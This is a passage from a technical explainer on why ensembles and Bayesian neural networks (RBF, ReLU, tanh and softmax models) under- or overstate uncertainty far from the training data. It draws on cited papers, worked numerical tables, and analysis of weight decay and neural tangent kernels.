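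Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tested basis functions of the form log(1 + |x − xⱼ|²), which grow without limit instead of fading. They reported that these did not make the uncertainty grow reliably away from the data either. When a model has few weights and many observations, little uncertainty may remain about any of the weights, so even large basis functions may add little uncertainty to the predictions.

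Approximating a GP can bring the problem back, even if the exact GP avoids it, as one with the SE kernel does. Exact GPs are slow to compute with many training points, so some methods replace them with a finite sum of basis functions. Quiñonero Candela showed in his doctoral thesis, *Learning with Uncertainty*, that these reduced-rank GPs are degenerate and have inappropriate predictive variances for the same reason.

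### Adding the missing uncertainty back

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela addressed this by adding one more bump at prediction time, centred on the test input. Its weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero. If the test input is far from the data, the new bump has height 1 there and is almost zero at every training input, so the data don't constrain its weight. The function's variance at the test input is then the full prior variance of that weight. If the test input is near the data, the observations constrain the new weight and the added uncertainty is small.

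They set the prior variance of the new weight to the variance of the training outputs, rather than learning it by the method used for the other weights. That method removes any bump that doesn't help to explain the training data. A bump far from all the data never helps, so the method would have removed the new bump where it was needed.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela compared the original machine, the augmented version and a GP with the SE kernel on Boston house prices and on the movements of a simulated robot arm. The scores below are average negative log probabilities of the test outputs, so lower is better.

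| Dataset | Relevance vector machine | With added bump | GP with SE kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

The added bump closed about a quarter of the gap to the GP on house prices and about a fifth on the robot arm. On house prices the squared error hardly changed (0.138 against 0.135), so the gain came from better variances. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects worse predictions, since the GP's squared error was only 0.092. The test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, so this is a weak test of extrapolation. But the machine kept only 27 relevance vectors on average for about 455 houses, so some test houses may have been far from all of them.

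Augmentation also removes much of the speed that made people use the relevance vector machine, because each prediction now needs the whole training set. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela offered it to confirm their diagnosis, not as a practical method. But it does explain how the SE kernel behaves, because adding infinitely many evenly spaced bumps across the whole input space produces exactly that kernel. Williams reached the same limit by letting u go to infinity. Every test input then has some bumps centred near it, and if no data lie nearby, the weights of those bumps keep their prior variance.

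Another remedy is to rescale the kernel so that the prior variance is the same everywhere. *Proposing a Localized Relevance Vector Machine for Pattern Classification* (Rismanchian and Rahimian, 2019) describes an earlier method of this kind and its drawback. Rescaling magnifies the faint tails of the bumps, which makes distant inputs strongly correlated, and the kernel is still degenerate. The earlier method therefore added a little independent noise to the function before rescaling. Far from the bumps, only the noise remains, so distant inputs become uncorrelated and keep their variance.

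Rismanchian and Rahimian trained a separate relevance vector machine for each test input on its nearest neighbours in the training set, so that the relevance vectors are as close to the input as the data allow. This can't help when an input is far from all the data, because its nearest neighbours are far away too. They evaluated the method by classification accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the uncertainty is right.

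The problem still occurs in new methods, including one that uses exact inference. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes*, built a GP for large datasets from basis functions that are zero outside a limited region, which reduces computation. They found that such models severely underestimate the uncertainty where there are no observations. With as many independent basis functions as training points, noise-free data determine every weight, so the only remaining variance comes from observation noise.

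Cao and colleagues also added a basis function, but a single one for all test inputs:

φ*(x) = Πᵢ (1 − Wᵢ(x))^α,

where Wᵢ is a bump with height 1 at training input i, and α controls how quickly the uncertainty grows. At each training input one of the factors is zero, so φ* is zero there and the predictive mean doesn't change. Far from the data every factor is close to 1, and the variance increases by φ*(x)², which is also close to 1. That limit is a reasonable prior variance if the outputs have been scaled to a variance of about 1, and an arbitrary number otherwise. All distant inputs also share the one extra weight, so the model is uncertain about the function's value at two remote places but certain that the two values are nearly equal. This doesn't matter for error bars at one input, though it could matter to someone who wants to know whether measuring at one remote place would settle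 the other.

### A finite network and its infinite limit

The calculations with Williams's kernel describe infinitely wide networks. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, checked whether a finite RBF network behaves the same way. They used 500 hidden units and a prior variance of 100 for the centres (u = 10), and sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They plotted the posterior standard deviation next to that of the corresponding infinite-width GP.

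Henning and colleagues used two small datasets with two inputs. One had 20 points in two clusters, around (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The other had 50 points in two concentric rings, the outer one between 8 and 9 units from the origin. At moderate distances from the origin, the finite network behaved much like a GP with the SE kernel. It was uncertain in the empty middle of the rings and in the space between them, where ordinary architectures had not shown uncertainty. It behaved worse at large distances, but they noted that a larger variance for the centres would improve this.

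Williams's formula predicts this. With two inputs, x² becomes the squared distance from the origin. If the bumps have a width of 1, the prior variance is 96% of its central value at the middle of each cluster, 67% at the outer edge of the outer ring, and 14% at a distance of 20. Every point of interest in the two datasets was therefore inside the region where the network's prior resembles the SE kernel.

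The formula also implies that the prior variance is constant if every input is the same distance from the origin, as Henning and colleagues pointed out. Scaling each input vector to length 1 would achieve this. But then no two inputs can be more than 2 units apart, so the scaling prevents the collapse mainly by ruling out very distant inputs.

### A bad approximation and a bad prior

Gal was right about the GP with the SE kernel, which has high predictive variance far from the data. Pearce and colleagues were right about the GP that results from putting a prior with finite variance on the weights of a wide RBF network. That GP has a different kernel, and its predictive variance is low far from the data.

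The predictive mean does not determine which of these GPs is the right comparison. A Bayesian version of one member of the five-network ensemble in the earlier worked example has a single bump at x = 0. If the bump's height has a prior variance of 1 and we condition on the same observation as the GP in that example, the exact posterior for the height has a mean of 0.976 and a standard deviation of 0.156. At x = 3, the function's standard deviation is 0.0017, compared with 0.0018 for the ensemble. A GP with the SE kernel, the same length-scale and the same observation has exactly the same predictive mean at every input, but its standard deviation at x = 3 is 1.00.

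The ensemble therefore approximates the one-bump posterior almost perfectly. It gives no useful warning about the input at x = 3 because the network's prior had already excluded any function that differs from zero that far out. Gal's example can show that an RBF ensemble is a poor indicator of ignorance, but not that it is bad at Bayesian inference. Pearce and colleagues answered the criticism of the inference. Their answer doesn't help a user who has received a prediction of zero with no error bar, because exact inference would have given the same result.

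Whether the exact posterior is overconfident depends on whether anyone believes the prior. Henning and colleagues imagine only two possible functions, which differ at every input. One noise-free observation rules out one of them, and the model is then rightly certain about the other, however far the input is from the observation. Similarly, a physicist measuring the light that a lamp adds to a dark field knows that this light fades to nothing with distance. An RBF prior centred on the lamp would be sensible, and so would high confidence in a value of zero a kilometre away.

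Most people who use RBF networks have no such knowledge and choose bumps because they are convenient. In 1995, Williams and colleagues criticised the habit of giving every weight the same simple prior, because the resulting prior over functions changes with the type of basis function. They recommended choosing the weight prior to approximate a desired covariance. Someone who knows no more about the function in one place than in another would want a prior variance that stays roughly constant. The SE kernel is a reasonable standard for that person, even though no finite-variance RBF network has that kernel.

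Better inference can only correct errors in approximating the posterior. If an ensemble reports less variance than the exact posterior for the same prior, more varied members or a better sampling method may close the gap. If the exact posterior has almost no variance, those changes will at best approximate it more closely, and only a different prior will help, such as one with more widely spread centres or an extra basis function. Both problems can occur together. For bumps of width 1 and centres with u = 1, the exact posterior at x = 3 has a standard deviation of 0.22, over a hundred times that of the five-member ensemble but less than a quarter of the SE kernel's. The ensemble falls short of 0.22 because all its bumps sit on the observation, whereas the prior also allows bumps further out. The gap between 0.22 and the SE kernel's standard deviation comes from the prior.

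## How ReLU, tanh and softmax outputs behave far from the data

In an RBF network, every term in the output approaches zero with distance from the data, but the hidden units of most other networks do not. A ReLU unit keeps rising linearly on one side, and a tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the proof for RBF ensembles covers neither. The sample variance depends on the type of unit and on whether the network outputs a number or class probabilities. For now, we assume that the trained members differ somewhat from one another.

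### ReLU networks in regression

Choose a direction u and move outwards from the origin along the ray x = tu, with t growing. A hidden unit in the first layer receives w·x + c, where w holds the unit's weights and c is its offset. Along the ray this is (w·u)t + c, a straight line in t, so it changes sign at most once. Beyond that point the unit is either always off or always on, and its output is zero or a straight line. The second layer then receives straight lines too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the output. Far enough out, member m is

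fₘ(tu) = aₘt + bₘ.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the same thing geometrically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is affine (a linear function plus a constant) in each of them. A ray that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so every ray eventually stays in one region that extends to infinity.

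The sample variance along the ray is therefore

v(tu) = Var(a) t² + 2 Cov(a, b) t + Var(b),

where Var and Cov are the sample variance and covariance across the members. Unless the slopes are all equal, the first term eventually dominates and the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance. Members with slopes of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and the same offset have a standard deviation of 0.4 at t = 1 and 40 at t = 100. This is the opposite of what happens in an RBF ensemble.

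The slopes can agree because the networks are all correct. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that ReLU networks learn a linear function correctly, even far from the data, if the training inputs are diverse enough. A small variance is justified in that case. In other cases, the differences between slopes depend on the initial weights and on any penalty on large weights.

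An ensemble's variance can grow away from the data and still be much too small. Rocha and colleagues fitted a ReLU network with ten hidden units to the curve x² between −1 and 4, and the error in that range reached 0.27. Suppose several such networks all pass through the right value at x = 4 and continue in straight lines. Let their slopes average 8, the slope of the curve at that point, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The ensemble's mean is then off by (x − 4)², while the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.4(x − 4). At x = 10 the mean is off by 36, or 15 standard deviations. At x = 40 it is off by 1,296, or 90 standard deviations.

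Averaging over more members doesn't guarantee a bounded prediction either. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide ReLU networks and some training sets, even the average over all initialisations grows without limit.

These results do not automatically apply to smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU. When Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network, its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear far out on one side and nearly zero on the other. This is probably because a layer contains some units that are nearly linear on one side and some that are nearly linear on the other.

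### Tanh units and layer normalisation

The input to a tanh unit is also a straight line in t, so the unit's output approaches −1 or 1, or stays constant if the line is flat. The later layers then receive nearly constant inputs, so each member's output approaches a constant. The sample variance approaches the variance of those constants.

Three ensemble members of the form A tanh(x/A), with A equal to 1.5, 2 and 3, all have slope 1 at the origin, so they fit data on the line y = x about equally well close to zero. The standard deviation of their outputs is 0.045 at x = 1 and 0.66 at x = 5. It then levels off at 0.76 and is the same at x = 50 and x = 500. If the true function continues along y = x, the ensemble's mean is off by about 63 standard deviations at x = 50 and about 650 at x = 500.

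Members can also level off at the same constant. Members equal to tanh(x + 0.5), tanh(x) and tanh(x − 0.5) have a standard deviation of 0.46 at x = 0 but only 0.0001 at x = 5, because all three approach 1. This can happen when the training data already reach a plateau and fix its height. The variance then collapses as completely as in Gal's example, but the shared output is the plateau's height instead of zero. Heskes's bootstrap networks also used tanh units, so their error bars, which widened just outside his data, could not have kept widening indefinitely.

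In *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal extrapolated the carbon dioxide curve using dropout networks with ReLU or tanh units. Over 1,000 dropout passes, the spread of the outputs grew with distance from the data in the ReLU networks but stayed bounded in the tanh networks. He drew the tanh band at eight standard deviations to make it visible, compared with two for the other models. He then tested dropout and three other ways of randomising a network on a noisier set of 5,000 points. With all four methods, uncertainty increased far from the data for ReLU units but not for tanh or sigmoid units.

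That pattern suggests that the type of unit mattered more than the method of randomising. These samples came from dropout, but the argument about straight lines and plateaus also applies to each member of an ensemble, so an ensemble should show the same two patterns. The dropout results don't show how wide an ensemble's spread would be, because switching units off changes the slopes differently from retraining.

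*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that, in models of the forces between atoms, uncertainty sometimes levelled off or fell under extreme extrapolation. Saturated tanh units may also explain this result, since the units were clearly saturated in one such case. But SchNet, a graph neural network with a different design, behaved similarly, so saturation is only a hypothesis.

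ReLU networks can also level off if they contain layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer, for each input, so that they have mean zero and standard deviation one across the layer's units. Far along a ray, the values all grow roughly in proportion to t. The rescaling cancels this growth, so the network approaches a constant, as a tanh network does.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that if an infinitely wide network contains at least one such operation, its output after training to convergence, averaged over initialisations, stays bounded for any training set. They also fitted ordinary networks to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, using five random seeds. The plain ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off. The bound depends on how gradient descent trains the network, since they showed that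 other weights can fit the data just as well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

The theorem describes the average output and doesn't give the variance between members. But if each member's output levels off, the variance must too, so an ensemble of ReLU networks with layer normalisation should not become steadily more uncertain with distance from the data.

### The confidence of a single classifier

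A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ).

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences matter. The largest probability is called the confidence.

Far out on a ray, every logit of a ReLU classifier changes linearly with t. The gap between the logit with the highest slope and the others therefore grows linearly too, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for networks built from ReLU or leaky ReLU units with fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers. Their theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region, which they considered a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions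 are directions in which two classes have the same slope, such as those along the boundary between them.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. This reduces every slope by the same factor, so the network still reaches the same confidence, but further from the data. Hein and colleagues also pointed out that rejecting low-confidence predictions can't catch these distant inputs, because the classifier's confidence in them is high.

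The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it applies naturally to quantities such as time or a sensor reading, but not directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Evidence from inputs at ordinary distances is also more encouraging. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes two tendencies of deep networks that push out-of-distribution inputs towards low confidence. One cause of failure it lists does not require a distant input. An unfamiliar input can produce the same last-layer values as a training input, and the softmax then gives both the same probabilities.

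Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF classifiers, unlike ReLU classifiers, give each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the centres, because all their logits go to zero there. For example, if there are ten classes and the bump heights for any two classes differ by at most 10 in total, summed over the centres, then every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is 3.1 length-scales from all the centres.

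An ensemble of RBF classifiers still has almost no variance far from its data, because every member outputs about 0.1 for every class. But the average prediction shows that the ensemble is uncertain. Gal's problem remains only for someone who looks at the disagreement between members and ignores their probabilities.

### Logit variance and probability variance

With ReLU classifiers, disagreement can grow in the logits while it disappears from the probabilities. Take two classes and three members, and let z be the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If z is 0.6t, 1.0t and 1.4t for the three members, the results are:

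| t | Standard deviation of z | Average probability | Standard deviation of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.9992 | 0.0014 |

Between t = 1 and t = 10, the standard deviation of the logits grows tenfold, while that of the probabilities falls by a factor of about 55. A small change in the logit z changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. As z grows, 1 − p shrinks roughly like exp(−z), which outweighs the linear growth in the spread of the logits.

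By t = 30, single-precision arithmetic rounds all three probabilities to exactly 1, so the computed variance is exactly zero. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* reports a similar problem in practice. Some networks' highest probability was 1.00000 for some training inputs and some out-of-distribution inputs, so those inputs could not be ranked by confidence.

If we measure the variance of z instead, it grows with distance. The measurement should use differences between logits, because a shift common to all classes would add variance without affecting any prediction. But the mean of z in this example grows as fast as its standard deviation. The mean is 2.5 standard deviations above zero at every distance, so a test of whether the members clearly favour one class gives the same result everywhere.

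### When members pick different classes

If one of the three slopes were −0.2 instead of 0.6, that member's probability for the first class would approach 0 while the other two members' probabilities approached 1. The average would approach 2/3, and the standard deviation would approach 0.58 instead of zero.

Far from the data, each ReLU member in effect casts a vote for one class, and the average probability of a class is its share of the votes. Five members and two classes allow only three outcomes:

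| Votes | Average confidence | Sample variance of the probability | Entropy of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.97 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and 1 bit is the maximum for two classes.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that the maximum probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy and the mutual information of a ReLU ensemble all converge to fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. They assumed that every logit in every member keeps responding to every feature. Mutual information, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

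Ulmer and Cinà concluded that these methods can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish that, since it shows only that the measures stop changing. If the ensemble splits 3 to 2, they settle at a value high enough to flag the input. The conclusion holds where the fixed value is no higher than on ordinary inputs, as with a unanimous vote.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on a small dataset of two interlocking half-moons. An ordinary ensemble had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ. They suggested that the final level of uncertainty depends on how much the members disagree.

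The five members of an ensemble have the same architecture and the same data, and they agree about the class where the data lie. Because they extrapolate linearly, they can also agree far from the data. They can therefore be unanimous in more than 1/16 of distant directions, which is the fraction expected if each member picked one of two classes independently and at random (2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16).

Suppose the slopes of z come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4, which matches the three members in the example. Only 0.6% of members would then have a negative slope, and five members would all agree about 97% of the time. Even fifty members would all agree 73% of the time, and one member with a negative slope would lower their average confidence only to 98%.

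*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that if training leads every random start to the same predictor, the expected disagreement falls to zero, no matter how little the data constrain the right answer. Trained members can come close to this. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), members with different weights computed nearly the same function.

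### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

All five networks in an ensemble may predict the same class simply because there are so few of them. A Gaussian distribution over the weights always gives some probability to weights that predict the other class. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) used this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* to limit the confidence of two-class classifiers.

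They treated z at each input as Gaussian, with mean m and variance s², and used a standard approximation for the average probability of the first class:

p ≈ σ(m / √(1 + (π/8)s²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to t, so the fraction approaches a constant and the confidence approaches a value below 1. With the slopes above, that value is σ(2.5/√(π/8)), or 98.2%. The exact limit is 99.4%, the probability that a slope drawn from the Gaussian is positive. This is also the share of the votes in an infinitely large ensemble drawn from that Gaussian.

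Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough. The confidence then has a limit no higher than

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest. Their theorem for a Gaussian over all the layers has a similar form. The bound is always below 1, but it can guarantee very little. If ‖μ‖ is 10 and λ is 0.01, it differs from 1 only in the seventieth decimal place.

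Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there and the prior variance of the weights. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. They therefore chose the prior variance to balance high confidence on held-out data against low confidence on images of random noise.

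Their two-class tests used the two handwritten digits that were hardest for a network to tell apart, along with noise images multiplied by 100 to put them far from the data. The last-layer Gaussian reduced average confidence on the scaled noise from the ordinary network's 100.0% to 67.5%. But it also reduced average confidence on ordinary test digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

The theorems cover only two-class problems, and results with more classes were mixed. With ten classes and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced average confidence to 17.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The ideal is 10%. For the network trained on all ten digits, the same method left confidence at 99.9%. The best version of a Gaussian over all the layers reduced that to 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues wrote that all their Bayesian methods performed well on the distant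 noise, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.9%.

### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

A Gaussian over finitely many weights does not reach full uncertainty because the mean and standard deviation of z grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made the standard deviation grow faster than the mean in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*.

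Consider ReLU functions max(0, x − c) with one input, where c is the point at which the function starts to rise. If there are finitely many, each with a random weight, the variance beyond the last starting point is a sum of terms proportional to (x − c)², so it grows like x². Now let the starting points fill the whole line from zero outwards, with independent weights whose variance per unit length is τ². At x, the variance is

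τ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3.

The extra factor of x appears because more functions switch on as x increases, and the data cannot constrain the weights of functions that start beyond the last training input. The infinite row of bumps behind the SE kernel maintains variance far from the data for a similar reason, although that variance stays constant instead of growing.

Kristiadi and colleagues placed such functions in both directions along every input dimension and added the resulting GP to an already trained Bayesian network. The GP leaves the mean of the logits unchanged, and its variance is zero at the origin, so it has little effect near data centred there. Far away, m grows like t and s like t^1.5, so the fraction inside σ goes to zero and the confidence falls to 1/2. Using the same kind of approximation as before, they proved that the confidence falls to 1/C with C classes.

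The table continues the example with slopes of mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4, and τ² = 0.01. The last two columns use the approximation for p.

| t | Average of the three members | Gaussian slope | Gaussian slope with infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.9992 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.701 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.569 |

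The limit of 1/2 doesn't depend on τ², but a larger τ² makes the confidence fall toward it closer to the data, so someone still has to choose τ². With the value used in the last column, the model is still 91% confident at t = 100. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned τ² on held-out data, and in one version they added noise images. When they scaled up test images from four datasets, confidence reached the uniform level after modest scaling. On handwritten digits, the Bayesian network without the extra features remained far above that level.

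They also tested unfamiliar images without scaling them, after adding infinitely many features to the hidden layers as well as the input. At a 95% true positive rate, the extra features reduced the detector's false positive rate from 24.8% to 3.9% for the network trained on digits. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the rate fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%, or to 24.2% when the tuning included noise images. A guarantee about the limit does not determine how much the confidence changes at the distances where unfamiliar photographs lie.

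## How initialisation and weight decay set the variance of trained networks

Far from the training data, a network's slopes and plateaus depend partly on weights that the data do not determine. In each ensemble member, these weights depend on the member's initial weights and on any penalty in the loss, so initialisation and the penalty largely determine how much the members disagree. This effect can be calculated exactly for a linear model.

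### Directions the data do not touch

Let f(x) = w·x, and choose w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w − w₀|².

The penalty pulls w towards a fixed vector w₀. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λ(w − w₀) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so w can differ from w₀ only in directions that those inputs span. In any direction at right angles to all of them, w has the same component as w₀.

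Suppose the only training input is (1, 0). The first weight moves towards the observed output, and the second stays at its value in w₀. At the test input (0, 5), the prediction is five times the second weight. If every member has w₀ = 0, they all predict 0 there and the sample variance is zero. If each member draws both components of its own w₀ from N(0, 1), the standard deviation of the predictions at (0, 5) is 5.

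An exact Bayesian model with an N(0, 1) prior on each weight also has a standard deviation of 5 at (0, 5), because the observation provides no information about the second weight. With λ and the noise variance both equal to 0.025, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.156 at the training input (1, 0), but the ensemble's is only 0.024. Random values of w₀ therefore preserve the right amount of uncertainty where the data provide no information, but too little elsewhere.

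Gradient descent without a penalty has the same effect as pulling w towards its initial value. Each step changes w by a multiple of the training inputs, so the second weight keeps its initial value. The members of an ordinary ensemble start with different second weights, so they still disagree after training.

Weight decay, the most common penalty in deep learning, is λ|w|², which amounts to setting w₀ = 0 for every member. Each step then multiplies the second weight by a number slightly below 1, which is 0.99995 for a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005. The standard deviation at (0, 5) falls from 5 to 3.0 after 10,000 steps and to 0.03 after 100,000. It shrinks by the same factor at any distance from the data. After enough steps the members agree as completely at (0, 500) as at (0, 0.5), because they have all reached the same solution.

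Real datasets also have directions in which the training inputs never vary. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, some border pixels are black in every training image. If black is encoded as 0, the first-layer weights on those pixels receive no gradient from the data. Without weight decay, they keep their random initial values, so a bright mark in the corner of a test image affects each ensemble member differently. Enough weight decay shrinks these weights to nearly zero, and the mark then has almost no effect on any member's output.

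### Units that are inactive on the training data

Nonlinear networks also have weights that the training data do not constrain. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and one hidden unit computes max(0, x − 2). It outputs zero for every training example, so neither its incoming nor its outgoing weight affects the loss. Beyond x = 2, it adds v(x − 2) to the prediction, where v is the outgoing weight. If each ensemble member keeps its initial v, drawn from N(0, 1), this unit alone gives the ensemble a standard deviation of 3 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 1.

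*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* calls weights like v "extrapolation parameters", because they affect new predictions but not the fit. In its toy problems, many hidden units are inactive over the whole range of the data.

Weight decay removes these units' contributions faster than it removes the untouched weight in the linear model, because each contribution depends on the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and both shrink. If the unit's offset decays at the same rate, the unit still starts to rise at x = 2, so it stays inactive on the data. With the learning rate and decay above, the standard deviation at x = 5 falls from 3 to 1.1 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.0001 after 100,000. Any disagreement left outside the data must come from units that are active on some training inputs. Those units can still give the members different slopes, so weight decay need not reduce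 a ReLU ensemble's variance to zero.

The equivalent in an RBF network is a bump centred far from the data. Its height has almost no effect on the loss, so without weight decay the height keeps its random initial value. If the networks in an ensemble had such bumps across a wide region, their predictions would disagree throughout it. The networks in Gal's ensemble have no such bumps, because all their bumps are centred on training inputs.

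*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* compares ensembles with and without weight decay on a toy regression problem. Weight decay pushed the networks towards a single solution, while networks trained without it stayed diverse but overfitted the data.

The results for classifiers are less tidy. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* also reports how often ensembles of five networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, gave one class a probability of at least 90%:

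| Test images | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (training data) | 73.3% | 63.4% |
| Colour photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% |

Only the noise images fit the simple prediction that weight decay makes an ensemble more confident on unfamiliar inputs. This is probably because the average confidence depends on how confident each network is, as well as on how much the networks disagree. Smaller weights give smaller logits, which make each network less confident, as the drop in confidence on the training images suggests.

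### The variance of a very wide network

For an infinitely wide network, there is an exact formula for the disagreement that survives training. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight. The tangent kernel is

T(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error at a training input x′, with learning rate η. Each weight changes by η(y′ − f(x′)) times its own derivative at x′, so the output at x changes by about

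η T(x, x′) (y′ − f(x′)).

T therefore measures how strongly training at x′ moves the prediction at x. In the linear model, ∇f(x) = x, so T(x, x′) = x·x′. This is zero for (1, 0) and (0, 5), which is why training at the first input left the prediction at the second unchanged.

In a finite network T depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled weights, both effects disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, collect the consequences. Before training, the network's function f₀ is a random draw from a GP with mean zero and some covariance K. After training to zero error on squared loss, with a small learning rate and no penalty, the function is

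f(x) = f₀(x) + T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their outputs. Training corrects the errors of f₀ at the training inputs, and T determines how much of that correction reaches x.

Only f₀ differs between members. The part of the trained function that varies is therefore f₀(x) − T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X), and averaging its square gives the variance of an infinitely large ensemble:

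V(x) = K(x, x) − 2 T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x) + T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ T(X, x).

The first term is the variance before training. The last is the variance of the correction, and the middle term accounts for the covariance between the correction and the initial function. At a training input, the three terms sum to zero. V(x) does not depend on the outputs y, so it is the same whether the ensemble's mean predicts well or badly.

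If T(x, X) is zero, training at X has no effect at x, and V(x) is the initial variance K(x, x). Doubling the initial weights of the last layer then doubles the standard deviation at x, even though the data are the same. For a wide network of localised bumps whose centres have a finite-variance prior, T(x, X) goes to zero with distance, but so does K(x, x), as in Williams's kernel. The initial networks already agree at distant inputs, so V(x) goes to zero even though training removes no variance there.

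ReLU units do not fade, and T(x, X) generally doesn't vanish with distance. Take one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units without offsets, with all initial weights drawn from N(0, 1) and the output scaled by one over the square root of the width. If θ is the angle between x and x′, then

K(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

T(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + |x||x′| (π − θ) cos θ / (2π).

The extra term in T comes from training the incoming weights. The table gives standard deviations at test inputs a distance of 5 from the origin, after training on the single input (1, 0). The last two columns are for exact, noise-free inference with a GP whose kernel is K or T.

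| Test input | Angle | Before training | Trained ensemble | GP with kernel K | GP with kernel T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0° | 3.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3.54, 3.54) | 45° | 3.54 | 2.35 | 2.32 | 3.83 |
| (0, 5) | 90° | 3.54 | 3.40 | 3.35 | 4.94 |
| (−3.54, 3.54) | 135° | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.53 | 4.99 |
| (−5, 0) | 180° | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 5.00 |

At (0, 5), the test input from the linear example, T is 0.80 instead of zero, but training still removes only 4% of the standard deviation. At (5, 0) training removes all of it, because a ReLU network without offsets is linear along any ray from the origin, so one observation determines its output on the whole ray. Exact inference also gives zero there, so the zero comes from the prior. All the non-zero entries grow in proportion to distance, as the earlier argument about slopes along a ray implies.

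At 135° the trained ensemble's standard deviation is slightly higher than before training. In a Bayesian model of this kind, observations can only reduce the variance, so the ensemble is not an exact posterior sample.

### Making the ensemble match a posterior

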